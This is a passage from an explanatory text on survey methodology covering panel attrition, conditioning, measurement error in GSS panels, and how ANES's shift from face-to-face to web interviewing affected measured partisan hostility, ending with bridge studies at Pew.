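Weighting by age removes all of the error in the first version but only about a sixth of it in the second. Panel researchers also have the leavers' first answers, which also helped Schnabel and colleagues study religion with the GSS re-interviews. If panel researchers weight the 340 supporters and 260 opponents back to 500 each, they get 50 percent in both versions.

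Even weighting by first answers fails if people leave because of something that happened after the first interview. Suppose 100 supporters turn against the policy, and all of them are among the 160 supporters who leave. True support has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. The people who remain haven't changed their minds, so the weighted estimate is still 50 percent, and the analyst reports no change.

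### Who drops out

Frankel and Hillygus (2013) studied dropout from two American panels in *Looking Beyond Demographics*. The GSS interviewed people mainly face to face in 2006, 2008 and 2010, and by the third interview it had lost 33 percent of those still eligible. ANES ran a 21-round online panel in 2008 and 2009, and 32 percent of those who completed the first round did not complete the fifth. ANES then offered some of the missing members $30 or $50 a round to return, and later extended the offer to others. By the last round the loss had fallen to 30 percent.

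The next table shows how much various characteristics raised or lowered the predicted chance of dropping out, with the others held constant. For characteristics measured on a scale, it compares people near the top with people near the bottom.

| Characteristic | GSS (points) | ANES (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Born abroad (GSS) or prefers another language (ANES) | +19 | +14 |
| More education | −20 | −9 |
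| Rated cooperative by the interviewer | −31 | – |
| More experienced interviewer | −10 | – |
| Slow to complete the first round | – | +27 |
| Needed a device from the survey firm to get online | – | +16 |
| Joined only for the money | – | +14 |
| Complained about the first round | – | +14 |
| More interested in politics | – | −12 |

Adding people's experience of the survey and their willingness to cooperate to the analysis barely changed the estimated effects of demographic characteristics, so weighting by age, race and education can't account for these two factors. But some of the largest effects apply to few people. Interviewers rated only about 3 percent of those who stayed in the GSS panel and 7 percent of those who left as uncooperative, so the 31-point difference can't have changed the panel's make-up much.

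In an example using the ANES panel, the bias from dropout was small. Frankel and Hillygus used the predictors of dropout to fill in the leavers' missing answers. This correction lowered the share who were very interested in the primary elections from 48 to 46 percent and daily newspaper reading from 37 to 35 percent. Concern about global warming stayed at 20 percent. Among those who stayed, women were significantly more interested in the campaign than men, but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction. However, the method infers leavers' answers from similar people who stayed, so it would miss a group like the 100 supporters who changed their minds and then left.

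Dropout distorts comparisons between elections less if it stays about the same from one election to the next. In the supplement to *The Politics of Survey Participation*, the share of ANES respondents who completed the post-election interview was lowest in 2016 but showed no consistent decline from 1980 to 2020. Politically interested people have long been more likely to stay in the election studies. This is a bigger problem when comparing the interviews before and after a single election, because dropout affects only the second.

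### What new recruits can reveal

Panel data alone can't show whether the people who left had changed their minds. A refreshment sample can help researchers estimate what the whole panel would look like if nobody had left. It consists of newly drawn people who answer the same questions at the same time as the remaining panel members.

In the example where 100 supporters changed their minds and left, a refreshment sample would show support at about 40 percent, or 400 of the original 1,000. The remaining members include 340 supporters, so the 400 who left must now include 60. They included 160 before, so the analyst can recover the 100 changes of mind missing from the panel data.

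The refreshment sample can't show which leavers changed their opinion. Perhaps 100 supporters turned against the policy and no opponents began to support it, or perhaps 130 supporters turned against it and 30 opponents began to support it. To choose between these possibilities, analysts need a further assumption, for instance that the link between leaving and current opinion is the same for former supporters and former opponents. Deng and colleagues (2013), in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, describe statistical models that combine a panel with refreshment samples, including one for panels whose members can skip a round and return.

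Refreshment samples also introduce errors. With 1,000 new recruits, the margin of error for overall support is about three points. Because leavers make up only 40 percent of the panel, the margin of error for the estimate of their support is more than seven points. Some of the people invited will also refuse, and they may well be the same sort of people who drop out of panels.

New recruits have also never answered the survey before, so a gap between them and the old members may come from attrition, conditioning or both.

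### How repeated interviewing changes answers

Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, argue that social scientists should worry more about conditioning, the effect of earlier interviews on later behavior and answers. Questions about voting may prompt a person to vote, or may only embarrass a nonvoter into claiming at the next interview to have voted. A respondent who had to describe a job in detail may say at the next interview that they are out of work, to avoid the follow-up questions. Practice can also make answers more accurate, because respondents learn what information they need to give.

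Bartels (1999), in *Panel Effects in the American National Election Studies*, compared ANES panel members with fresh samples interviewed at the same time. Substantial bias seemed fairly rare in typical statistical models of political attitudes and behaviour, even when the two groups clearly differed in their characteristics. Campaign interest and turnout were exceptions, and Bartels recommended discounting or adjusting panel data on both. Attrition and conditioning could both have contributed, since interested people are more likely to stay in the panel and political interviews may make respondents more interested.

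The GSS's overlapping panels allow a cleaner comparison because, in 2008, some people were giving their second interview and others their first. Halpern-Manners (2013), in a dissertation also titled *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, compared those who had joined in 2006 with those who joined in 2008. The 2010 round makes it possible to limit both groups to people who came back for a second interview, so that dropout doesn't create differences between them. The comparison suggested that conditioning could affect answers to a wide range of GSS questions about attitudes and behaviour.

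In a separate experiment on an internet panel, Halpern-Manners asked randomly chosen groups different questions at the start, then asked everyone the full set a month or a year later. Conditioning was strongest when the surveys were close together and the questions concerned past events that are hard to recall on the spot. The effects found on the GSS are therefore a little surprising, because its interviews are two years apart and mostly cover opinions.

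Members of Pew's American Trends Panel answer surveys about twice a month. By October 2020, those who had joined in 2014 had taken an average of 58. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) tested whether repeated interviewing changes people's answers, using questions that Pew's staff thought most susceptible. After a November 2019 survey about news, Pew randomly chose 1,000 members to receive no more questions on that subject for months and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. Both groups and some new recruits then took another news survey in August 2020.

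Pew mainly worried that repeated questions would make members follow politics more closely. The experiment found no sign of this. Among members who had often answered questions about news, 50 percent said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57 percent of those who had rarely answered them. On how often people discuss politics, the figure was 24 percent for new recruits and 18 percent for existing members whom Pew had asked less often.

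Pew Research Center thinks the most likely explanation is that members answer more honestly as they come to trust the organisation. They may also have grown tired and started rushing. It is hard to tell without a record of their news habits. In either case, a panel that kept the same members and kept asking them about politics could show a seven-point drop in reported interest even though their habits had not changed.

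Pew also compared members who had joined in different years, using weights to adjust for dropout. Six of the 35 comparisons on following government showed a significant difference, and none of the 20 on party identification did. Official records showed no change in how often members voted after joining. However, longer-standing members were more likely to say they had registered to vote. In October 2018, 76 percent of that year's recruits said so, compared with 79 percent of those from 2015 and 2017 and 82 percent of those from 2014. Pew suggests that joining the panel prompts people to register. Another possible explanation is that unregistered people were more likely to leave and the weights did not fully adjust for this.

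Pew Research Center concludes that conditioning adds little error to its estimates, and regular recruitment helps by mixing new members with experienced ones. The null results on party identification are reassuring for studies of partisanship that use the panel. They are less reassuring for political interest, because attrition and conditioning can offset each other. Dropout raises the share of politically interested people in a panel, while repeated interviewing may lead members to report less interest. Old members and new recruits could then give similar answers even if both effects were large.

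Researchers who have no independent fresh sample must rely on a weaker test. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which describes a panel of Austrian voters, related the quality of people's answers to the number of rounds they had completed, up to 23. People who complete 23 rounds are probably more conscientious than average to begin with, which could hide any decline in answer quality caused by repeated interviewing.

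### Random error and lasting change

A different answer at the second interview doesn't always mean a person has changed their mind. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people support a law, 100 oppose it, and nobody ever changes, but at each interview one person in ten gives the wrong answer by mistake. Every round will record 180 opponents, of whom 90 are real and 90 are supporters who answered wrongly. The total is too high but stays the same. Between any two rounds, however, 90 people will seem to switch from opposition to support, and another 90 from support to opposition. If a campaign ran between the two interviews, analysts may credit it with persuading half of the 180 apparent opponents.

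A third interview helps separate slips from lasting changes. People who have really changed should tend to repeat their new answer. In the example, only half of those who switched would repeat it, because the slip was as likely at the first interview as at the second.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this logic to 183 attitudes and behaviours in the GSS panels from 2006 to 2014. They compared two accounts of how adults answer. On one, which they call active updating, people start from their last position and revise it, and the revision lasts. On the other, the settled dispositions model, everyone has a fixed position and strays from it only temporarily. They predicted the third answer from the first two:

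**expected third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]**

Here β (beta) measures how consistent people's answers are, and φ (phi) is the relative weight of the second answer. If positions are settled, both earlier answers predict the later one equally well and φ is 0.5. If people make lasting changes, the second answer predicts it better and φ moves towards 1.

For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for about 40 percent of them Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of those repeated the new answer at the third. About 129 would have done so if every change had been temporary, so Kiley and Vaisey see evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1 percent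 of the sample. That may be slightly low. If everyone who really changed repeated the new answer and the rest split evenly between the new answer and the old one, then 37 people really changed, which is still under 2 percent.

Lasting change was more common on some subjects, such as gay rights, where all six questions showed it at a time when leading politicians were also changing their positions. People who changed their party or started going to church also tended to keep to the change. On several questions, lasting change was concentrated among younger adults.

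Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analysed each question separately in each of the three panels, for 536 tests in total. The settled model fitted better in 71 percent of the tests and the updating model in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three items showed updating in all three panels: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

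Each of these panels lasted only four years. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panel studies and found strong support for the view that people keep making lasting changes throughout life. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. If 1 percent of adults make a lasting change on some question every two years, nearly a fifth will have done so after 40 years.

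The 2020 method is also poorly suited to detecting a shift that moves everyone in the same direction, because the constant in the equation absorbs it. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs of updating on legal marijuana, so they attributed the growth in support mainly to generational replacement. But support also rose among people who stayed in the panels. Dropout made the panel's level of support slightly too high, but neither dropout nor generational replacement can explain a rise among the same people.

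The panels also don't show how widespread the change was. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) point out in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* that the same average shift can come from many people moving a little or a few people moving a lot. They simulated a million combinations of how many people changed their views on marijuana, how far and in which direction they moved, and how much error the answers contained. The 911 combinations that closely matched the GSS data included both kinds of change.

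Identifying the individuals who changed is harder still. Keskintürk and colleagues created artificial panels in which they knew who had changed, then tried to pick those people out from their answers. They identified 43 percent in panels modelled on the marijuana data and 36 percent in panels modelled on a GSS question about abortion. More interviews helped, but even with 17 rounds in 34 weeks, they missed about four in ten.

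## How web interviewing affected the measured rise in partisan hostility

Much of the evidence that American partisans have come to dislike each other comes from one set of ANES questions. Respondents rate parties, politicians and social groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, where ratings above 50 are favorable and ratings below 50 are unfavorable. Affective polarization is the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the opposing one, so a Democrat who gives the Democratic Party 70 and the Republican Party 30 has a gap of 40 degrees.

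*Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) reports that the average gap between partisans' ratings of their own party and the opposing party rose from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020. Partisans rated their own party about as warmly as before but the other much more coldly. The share who gave the opposing party a zero rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 40 percent in 2020.

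Over the same period, ANES moved from face-to-face to web interviews, almost completely by 2020. Tyler and Iyengar, who had both worked for ANES, tested whether this change or three other features of the survey could have produced the measured rise in partisan hostility. A general increase in negativity is unlikely to explain the rise, because partisans' ratings of most other groups, such as Catholics, the middle class and the poor, did not fall in the same way.

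### Too many keen partisans

A long survey about politics may put off people who find politics dull. If more of them refuse each year, the remaining respondents will look increasingly partisan. Tyler and Iyengar tested this by comparing ANES with the GSS, which asks about party allegiance in the same words but spends much less time on politics. Since the mid-1990s, strong partisans have made up a growing share of partisans in ANES, but their share in the GSS stayed roughly level until the 2021 survey, which was conducted mostly on the web.

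Strong partisans have larger thermometer gaps, so having too many of them in a sample raises the average. Suppose the gap averages 60 degrees among strong partisans and 35 among weaker ones. The overall average will be 47.5 degrees if half the partisans in the sample are strong, and 45 if 40 percent are. When Tyler and Iyengar recalculated the ANES averages using the GSS's mix of strong and weaker partisans, the rise from 1978 to 2020 shrank only slightly, from 30.9 to 29.3 degrees, because the gap had widened in both groups.

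That calculation assumes that a strong partisan who agrees to take the ANES survey is no more hostile than one who takes the GSS. The two organisations tested this after the 2020 election by inviting 1,734 members of a GSS panel to fill in the ANES post-election questionnaire, and 1,164 did. The questionnaire asked about Joe Biden and Donald Trump but not the parties, so the comparison used ratings of the candidates. Among strong partisans, the average gap between the two candidates' ratings was 3.7 degrees smaller in the ANES sample than among the GSS members, and among weaker partisans it was 2.2 degrees larger. Neither difference was statistically significant.

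The test is reassuring but not very precise. Given its margin of error, the gap among weaker partisans could be as much as 8 degrees larger in ANES than in the GSS. The GSS members had also agreed to repeated interviews, so their answers can't show how people who avoid both surveys feel about the other party.

### Priming by political questions

Before ANES respondents rate the parties, they answer about 70 questions on candidates, parties and voting. These questions may remind them which side they are on and make them harsher towards the other, an effect psychologists call priming.

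In May 2022, Tyler and Iyengar tested whether answering political questions first changes how people rate the parties. They randomly assigned half of 1,000 YouGov panel members to answer about 40 political questions taken from ANES, and the other half to answer questions about their phones, shopping, hobbies and food. After 10 to 12 minutes, both groups rated the parties. The average gap between party ratings was about 2 degrees smaller in the political group, a difference well within the margin of error. The result makes a priming effect of more than about 4 degrees unlikely.

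Three features of the study may have weakened the contrast between the groups. Everyone answered a question about party allegiance halfway through. The invitation, which Tyler and Iyengar reproduce in their *Online Appendix for “Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators”* (2023), mentioned questions about politicians. The political part was also much shorter than an ANES interview.

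In another comparison in the appendix, GSS panel members rated the candidates at the end of a GSS interview in August or September 2020 and again in the ANES questionnaire after the election. The average gap between the candidates' ratings grew by 4.6 degrees. Priming could have contributed, but so could the election itself, which was close and whose loser refused to concede.

Priming better explains a high level of hostility than a rise in it, because ANES has always been a survey about politics.

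### The web and face-to-face samples of 2012 and 2016

Survey mode made a much larger difference. The average gap was 7.9 degrees wider among web respondents than among face-to-face respondents in 2012, and 8.8 degrees wider in 2016.

ANES drew the web and face-to-face samples separately, so these comparisons are not randomised. The 2012 web respondents came from a commercial panel whose members had already taken an average of 324 surveys, according to *Assessing the Implications of a Mode Change* (Hillygus, Valentino and colleagues, 2017), a report for the ANES board. In 2016 ANES recruited new people for the web sample. ANES tried the web partly to save money. In 2016 a face-to-face case cost about $3,050 and a web case about $400, before staff and overheads.

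| | 2012 face to face | 2012 web | 2016 face to face | 2016 web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews before the election | 2,054 | 3,860 | 1,181 | 3,090 |
| Response rate (%) | 38 | 2 | 50 | 44 |
| Source of respondents | Newly recruited | Existing panel | Newly recruited | Newly recruited |

Many differences between the modes shrank in 2016, when the web sample changed, which led Hillygus and colleagues to suspect that the experienced panel had caused them. The difference in partisan hostility did not shrink, so the panel was probably not the main reason for it. A measurement effect is plausible, since Pew's randomised experiment also found partisans harsher about the other side's politicians on the web.

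*Comparing Face-to-face and Web Modes in the ANES 2016 Time Series Study* (Guggenheim, McClain and colleagues, 2019) reports that face-to-face respondents, who rated the Republican Party aloud, gave it an average of 46.6 degrees, compared with 41.8 on the web. They rated black, Hispanic, white and Asian Americans privately on the interviewer's laptop, and those averages were all within a degree of the web figures. Privacy alone doesn't seem to explain the contrast, because face-to-face respondents also rated Jews and scientists aloud, and those ratings hardly differed between modes.

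Part of the difference in hostility may come from how respondents are classified as partisans. In 2012, web respondents who called themselves independent could choose "neither party" when asked which party they leaned towards, while face-to-face respondents had to volunteer that answer. As a result, 16 percent of the web sample and 10 percent of the face-to-face sample counted as pure independents, whom the polarization measure excludes. For example, 90 of every 100 people might be partisans with an average gap of 35 degrees. If six of them, with an average gap of 10, choose "neither party" instead, the average for the remaining 84 rises to about 37 even though nobody's feelings have changed.

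### Estimating the missing face-to-face figure for 2020

To separate the trend from the change of mode, Tyler and Iyengar estimated what face-to-face respondents would have said in 2020. They based the estimate on 1,747 Democrats and Republicans who had answered on the web in both 2016 and 2020. These respondents' average gap grew by 9.0 degrees, which a switch from interviewer to web can't explain because they used the same mode both times.

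Tyler and Iyengar then related each person's change to ten characteristics recorded in 2016, including age, education, region and strength of partisanship, and to pairs of these characteristics. They used the resulting formula to predict how much each face-to-face respondent of 2016 would have changed by 2020. The average predicted change was 9.6 degrees, which they added to the 2016 face-to-face figure. Filling in missing answers from related information is called imputation.

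On this estimate, the party gap grew by 18.9 degrees between 1980 and 2020, compared with 27.1 degrees when respondents from all survey modes are included. The change of mode therefore accounts for about 30 percent of the reported rise.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- People with the same ten characteristics changed by the same amount on average, whichever sample they belonged to.
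- An interviewer would have recorded as much change as the web questionnaire did.
- Web respondents who returned in 2020 had changed in the same way as similar people who dropped out.

The last of these is doubtful, because the politically interested people who tend to stay in a panel may also have grown more hostile during Trump's first term. Tyler and Iyengar give a standard error of only 0.27 degrees for the predicted change, but note that it may not cover errors in the prediction itself.

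These assumptions matter more for recent years than for the whole period. ANES used interviewers throughout 1980 to 2016 and measured a rise of 9.3 degrees. The other 9.6 degrees, about half of the corrected rise, were imputed for the four years after 2016. The claim that hostility has grown since 1980 therefore holds without the imputation, but the claim that its growth sped up sharply after 2016 depends on people who answered online.

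A change in question wording also affects the starting point. According to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), ANES asked people to rate "Democrats" and "Republicans" until 1982, then switched to "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party". Some research suggests that the newer wording makes people think of the other party's leaders and activists, whom they like less than its ordinary supporters. Correcting for interview mode does not remove any such wording effect from the 18.9 degrees.

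### Face-to-face interviews return in 2024

Tyler and Iyengar's series ends in 2020. In 2024 ANES again interviewed some people face to face, so analysts can extend the interviewer series with actual answers. ANES asked the party thermometer questions before the election, when it interviewed 1,042 members of its new in-person sample, nearly all face to face. The new web sample had 2,308 respondents, and the panel that began in 2016 had another 2,171.

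Good Authority reports that respondents who spoke to an interviewer gave the opposing party an average rating of 48 degrees in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. Partisan hostility has therefore continued to grow even among these respondents. In years with both interviews and self-completed surveys, people who completed the survey themselves gave ratings roughly 6 to 8 degrees lower.

The new figures also leave open whether the imputed rise was too large. If the gap widened by 9.6 degrees between 2016 and 2020 and people rated their own party as before, their rating of the other party would have fallen from 31 to about 21 by 2020, then risen to 26 by 2024. Perhaps hostility did ease after 2020, or perhaps people also felt warmer towards their own party in 2020. ANES has no face-to-face interviews from 2020, so its data can't show directly which explanation is right.

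The return of interviewers can also make hostility appear to fall when it hasn't. Interviewers conducted about 19 percent of the pre-election interviews in 2024. If the mode difference is still about 8 degrees, including these respondents lowers the average gap by about 1.5 degrees before weighting, compared with a survey done entirely on the web. Anyone comparing the full 2020 and 2024 samples could mistake this for a real decline in hostility.

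The panel offers a way to separate measurement from selection because it includes people whom ANES interviewed face to face in 2016 and on the web in 2024. If their gap grew more than that of similar members who used the web both times, the extra growth would be an estimate of the measurement effect.

### Democracy, emotions and political knowledge

Other ANES trends have the same problem. Ejaz and Thornton (2023), in *Survey mode and satisfaction with democracy*, found that face-to-face respondents were more likely than web respondents to be satisfied with how American democracy works, by 16.5 percentage points in 2012 and 7.5 points in 2016. The 2016 difference is about as large as the usual gap in satisfaction between those who voted for the winning candidate and those who voted for the loser.

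Hillygus and colleagues found large personality differences between the 2012 face-to-face and web samples, with face-to-face respondents more open to new experiences. They suspected that people willing to answer hundreds of surveys alone differ from people willing to let a stranger into their home for 90 minutes. Ejaz and Thornton treat interview mode as almost randomly assigned because the samples had similar demographics after weighting, but the personality differences make that hard to accept for 2012. The 2016 figure is probably the better guide to the measurement effect, although it too may include some selection.

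Web respondents also reported more anger and fear about the other party's presidential candidate. Oceno (2025), in *How social desirability bias impacts the expression of emotions*, found gaps of between 5 and 12 percentage points among both Democrats and Republicans in 2012 and 2016, controlling for demographics, political interest and knowledge. This fits the idea that people tone down hostility in front of a stranger.

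The results for hope and pride are less consistent with this pattern. In 2012, Democrats expressed more of both about Barack Obama to an interviewer than on the web, while in 2016 Republicans expressed more of both about Trump on the web. Oceno suggests that enthusiasm for the first black president was socially desirable and enthusiasm for Trump was not. That may be right, but Oceno had predicted no mode difference for positive emotions and offered the explanation afterwards. Guggenheim and colleagues also found that 13 percent of all web respondents in 2016 always felt proud of Obama, compared with 8 percent face to face. If pride in Obama was socially desirable, one would expect the face-to-face figure to be higher.

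Political knowledge differs even more between modes, though probably for other reasons. In 2012, 39 percent of web respondents and 21 percent of face-to-face respondents correctly identified John Roberts as chief justice of the Supreme Court. *Data Collection Mode Effects On Political Knowledge* (Liu and Wang, 2014) found significant differences on 10 of 13 questions, and web respondents did better on eight of those. Liu and Wang suspected that web respondents were looking up answers but had no direct evidence.

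Shyness about guessing wrong can't explain the whole difference. Face-to-face respondents typed some answers into the interviewer's laptop without saying them aloud, and web respondents still did better. For example, 39 percent of web respondents correctly gave the length of a senator's term, compared with 25 percent of those using the laptop. Looking up the answer would have been awkward with the interviewer sitting there.

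An experiment in Las Vegas in 2011 suggests that both cheating and reluctance to guess play a part. According to Hillygus and colleagues, researchers at a CBS facility in a casino hotel randomly assigned people to a live interviewer or a desktop computer. People using the computer did better on all ten knowledge questions, but only about a third of the differences were significant. The advantage was also much smaller than in ANES, perhaps because people in the hotel had less chance to look things up than people at home. When asked what office the vice president held, 63 percent of people with an interviewer said "don't know", compared with 27 percent of those at the computer.

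Pooling the face-to-face and web samples can hide differences between them. In the 2012 study, reported turnout fell well below its long-term trend among face-to-face respondents and rose among web respondents, but looked stable when analysts combined the two. Hillygus and colleagues therefore advise researchers to analyse the samples separately first.

Relationships between answers are often less sensitive to mode than the answers themselves. Ejaz and Thornton found that voting for the winner was linked to greater satisfaction about equally strongly in both modes, and Oceno found few differences between modes in how emotions related to campaigning. Knowledge is an exception, because its relation to turnout in 2012 depended on which sample researchers used.

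### Which thermometer reading to believe

Tyler and Iyengar decline to say whether the web or the face-to-face answers are more accurate, because they have no measure of how people behave towards the other party. Good Authority is more confident that interviewers make people soften their views. If so, ANES underestimated partisan hostility for most of its history.

Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, thinks it more likely that surveys exaggerate hostility. A baseball fan may give a rival team's supporters a zero yet enjoy a beer with one of them, because a harsh survey answer has no consequences. In one survey Fiorina cites, about one in five baseball fans said they would be upset if their child married a fan of a rival team, only slightly below the share of partisans who objected to a marriage across party lines. Other studies found that paying people for correct answers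 removed nearly half of their partisan errors about facts, which suggests that some had been answering out of loyalty to their side. This evidence is a good reason not to read a low rating as hatred, but exaggeration explains a rise in measured hostility only if people have become more inclined to exaggerate.

Even the 30 percent figure depends on treating the face-to-face answers as the standard. By the web standard, the rise since 1980 is unknown, because nobody answered ANES on the web that year. If web respondents would have shown a gap about 8 degrees wider then too, the rise is about 19 degrees by either standard. But the difference between modes may have been smaller in 1980, because people who only mildly disliked the other party had less to hide from an interviewer. If the two modes would have given the same result that year, the rise by the web standard is the full 27 degrees, and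 the face-to-face interviews missed part of it.

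## Comparing old and new methods side by side at Pew and the GSS

ANES did no face-to-face interviews in 2020, so Tyler and Iyengar had to estimate what interviewers would have recorded. A survey organisation can avoid this problem by running a bridge study, in which it repeats the old method on a fresh sample while introducing the new one. Both surveys run at about the same time, so any gap between their results should come from the methods or from chance.

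### What a bridge study measures

Suppose 50 percent of people supported a policy in the last telephone survey and 42 percent do in the first web survey. If a telephone bridge study run alongside the web survey finds 47 percent, then support fell by three points as measured by telephone, and the change of method accounts for the other five. The three-point estimate depends only on the two telephone surveys, so a larger web sample wouldn't make it more precise. With 1,500 respondents in each telephone survey, the estimate's margin of error is at least 3.6 points, so support may not have fallen at all.

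Changing a survey's method without running the old and new versions side by side can leave a permanent break in a series. The National Health Interview Survey, which the American government has run since the 1950s, was radically redesigned in 1997 without such an overlap. Its figures then made it look as if childhood asthma had become less common, according to *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (van den Brakel and Roels, 2010). Researchers who used the same survey to study obesity analysed the years before and after the redesign separately.

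Van den Brakel and Roels had a similar problem at Statistics Netherlands, which moved its questions on social participation and the environment into a new survey in 2005. Interviewers now telephoned people instead of visiting them, and only in autumn. The questionnaire and the topic that interviewers announced at the start also changed, and the new survey missed people without a listed telephone number.

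A bridge study would have measured only the combined effect of these changes. To separate their effects, the office would have had to give randomly assigned groups different combinations of old and new features, and testing every combination of five changes takes 32 groups. Van den Brakel and Roels consider such experiments hard to fit into ordinary fieldwork. Researchers can sometimes isolate one change with data they already have. The old Dutch survey had covered people with and without listed phone numbers, so researchers could use it to estimate the effect of leaving out those without listed numbers, which explained a substantial part of the break.

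Most bridge studies draw a separate sample for each method, such as telephone numbers for one and home addresses for the other. The gap between the results then reflects both differences in who responds (the selection effect) and differences in how the method leads people to answer (the measurement effect). To isolate the measurement effect, researchers have to recruit people first and then randomly assign them to a mode, as Pew did in its 2014 experiment.

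Wright, Tomova and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement*, randomly assigned 1,800 people in England aged 20 to 40 to answer on the web, by video or in person. Participants agreed to take part before they knew which mode they would use. Web respondents tended to report worse health, lower life satisfaction and more money trouble. Few of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a small effect, and none reached 0.3. Men and people with few qualifications were more common among those who completed the in-person survey, so the researchers adjusted for gender, education and social grade.

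A pollster who only wants to continue a trend often doesn't need to separate the two effects, because they only have to remove the combined gap from the series. Separating the effects matters more for deciding which result to believe, or whether the gap will be the same next year.

Bridging is also optional. *Transitions from Telephone Surveys to Self-Administered and Mixed-Mode Surveys* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, mentions statistical modelling and starting a new series as alternatives. Experts advising the National Household Travel Survey recommended putting data quality first in 2017, because surveys had changed so much since 2009 that comparisons over time were no longer useful.

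The University of Michigan was much more careful with its monthly survey of consumers. It collected web answers alongside the official telephone survey for more than seven years before phasing in the web over four months. The index of consumer sentiment had a correlation of 0.97 between the two modes, which means they rose and fell together almost perfectly. But the correlation would be just as high if the web index were always ten points lower, and phasing in the web would only spread that drop over four months.

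### Political values by telephone and online in 2019

In September 2019, Pew Research Center surveyed nearly 10,000 members of its online panel about their political values and ran a parallel survey by telephone. Many of the questions had been asked by telephone for decades.

| Answer | Telephone (%) | Online (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The economic system unfairly favours powerful interests | 60 | 70 |
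| Good diplomacy is the best way to ensure peace | 62 | 73 |
| Newcomers from other countries threaten American customs and values | 33 | 41 |
| Newcomers strengthen American society | 61 | 57 |
| Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient | 55 | 56 |

The economic question shows how badly a change of mode can mislead. In the summer of 2017, 65 percent of telephone respondents said the economic system unfairly favoured powerful interests. Comparing that figure with the 2019 online result would suggest a five-point rise in discontent, but the telephone trend shows a five-point fall. On the government waste question, switching modes would have made no noticeable difference.

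The online answers were more critical of the economic system, usually a liberal position, but also more hostile to immigration, so they did not lean consistently to the left or right.

Part of the difference on diplomacy comes from people who didn't choose a side. On the telephone, 10 percent said they didn't know or volunteered "both" or "neither", while 1 percent of online respondents skipped the question. Leaving these people out reduces the gap from 11 points to about five. The rest could come from how people answered or from who took part, since the panel and the telephone survey used different samples. Pew Research Center judged that differences in sampling and weighting had a negligible effect on nearly all the estimates.

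Differences between the parties varied less by mode than the overall figures did. On ten values that Pew has tracked by telephone since 1994, Republicans and Democrats were an average of 39 points apart online and 36 by telephone. On 12 of 18 questions that made people choose between two statements, the party gap online was within five points of the gap by telephone, and the largest discrepancy was ten points. If a change of mode moves both parties' answers by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same.

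The effect of survey mode doesn't always cancel out when the parties are compared. Among Republicans, 54 percent told a telephone interviewer that newcomers threaten American values, and 67 percent said so online. Among Democrats, the figures were 15 and 20 percent. The party gap was therefore 39 points by telephone and 47 online. Pew's 2014 experiment had found a much larger distortion in the gap between black and white Americans' views of discrimination. Even the small average difference of three points between the telephone and online party gaps could mislead somebody studying recent polarization, because the average gap in the telephone surveys had not changed for two years.

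Wright and colleagues also found that mode affected the relationships between answers less than the answers themselves. They used their experiment to simulate what two British studies of young adults would have found if everyone had answered on the web. The strength of relationships between variables changed by an average of only 0.004 standard deviations. Most of the variables concerned health, money and daily life, so the result may not apply to questions on which one party's supporters are much more guarded than the other's.

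### Three ways of asking about religion

In 2021, Pew Research Center compared measures of religion from three kinds of survey. Interviewers conducted the telephone polls in 2019 and 2020, and the online panel answered in August 2020. The third, the National Public Opinion Reference Survey, went to randomly chosen addresses in the summer of 2020, and people could reply online or on paper.

The address survey and the panel both let people answer without an interviewer, but only the address survey offered a paper form. If those two surveys agree but differ from the telephone polls, the likely cause is the interviewer. If the panel differs from both the address survey and the telephone polls, it is probably missing some kinds of people.

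| | Telephone (%) | Web or paper (%) | Online panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No religion | 28 | 28 | 32 |
| Prays daily | 49 | 48 | 44 |
| Religion is very important | 48 | 45 | 39 |
| Attends services at least monthly | 43 | 33 | 32 |

The panel had too many people with no religion and too few who prayed daily, which suggests that it was missing religious people who dislike answering surveys online. Pew Research Center therefore began weighting the panel to match the address survey on religious affiliation. This lowered the share with no religion to 28 percent and raised the share who prayed daily to 45 percent. But even after the new weighting, only 34 percent of the panel reported attending services at least monthly, so Pew attributes the higher telephone figure to social desirability bias.

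The pandemic probably does not explain this result. Many churches were closed in the summer of 2020, but people seem to have described their usual habits, since the panel's answers had barely changed from the summer before, when 31 percent reported monthly attendance.

It also seems unlikely that the telephone polls just reached more religious people, because they found almost the same share praying daily as the address survey did. But the comparison is still weaker than an experiment. The address survey's response rate was 29 percent, more than 20 points above that of the telephone polls, so the two must have reached partly different people. Pew's randomised experiment of 2014 found almost no difference in weekly attendance between modes, so some of the ten-point gap in monthly attendance may be a selection effect.

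### Green, yellow and red questions

Pew's largest study of American religion, the Religious Landscape Study, was a telephone survey in 2007 and 2014. In 2023–24, Pew instead mailed invitations to randomly chosen households, and 36,908 people took part, 60 percent of them online, 37 percent on paper and 3 percent by telephone. NORC also conducted a telephone bridge study for Pew in the second half of 2023, completing 1,519 interviews from a sample of more than 211,000 phone numbers.

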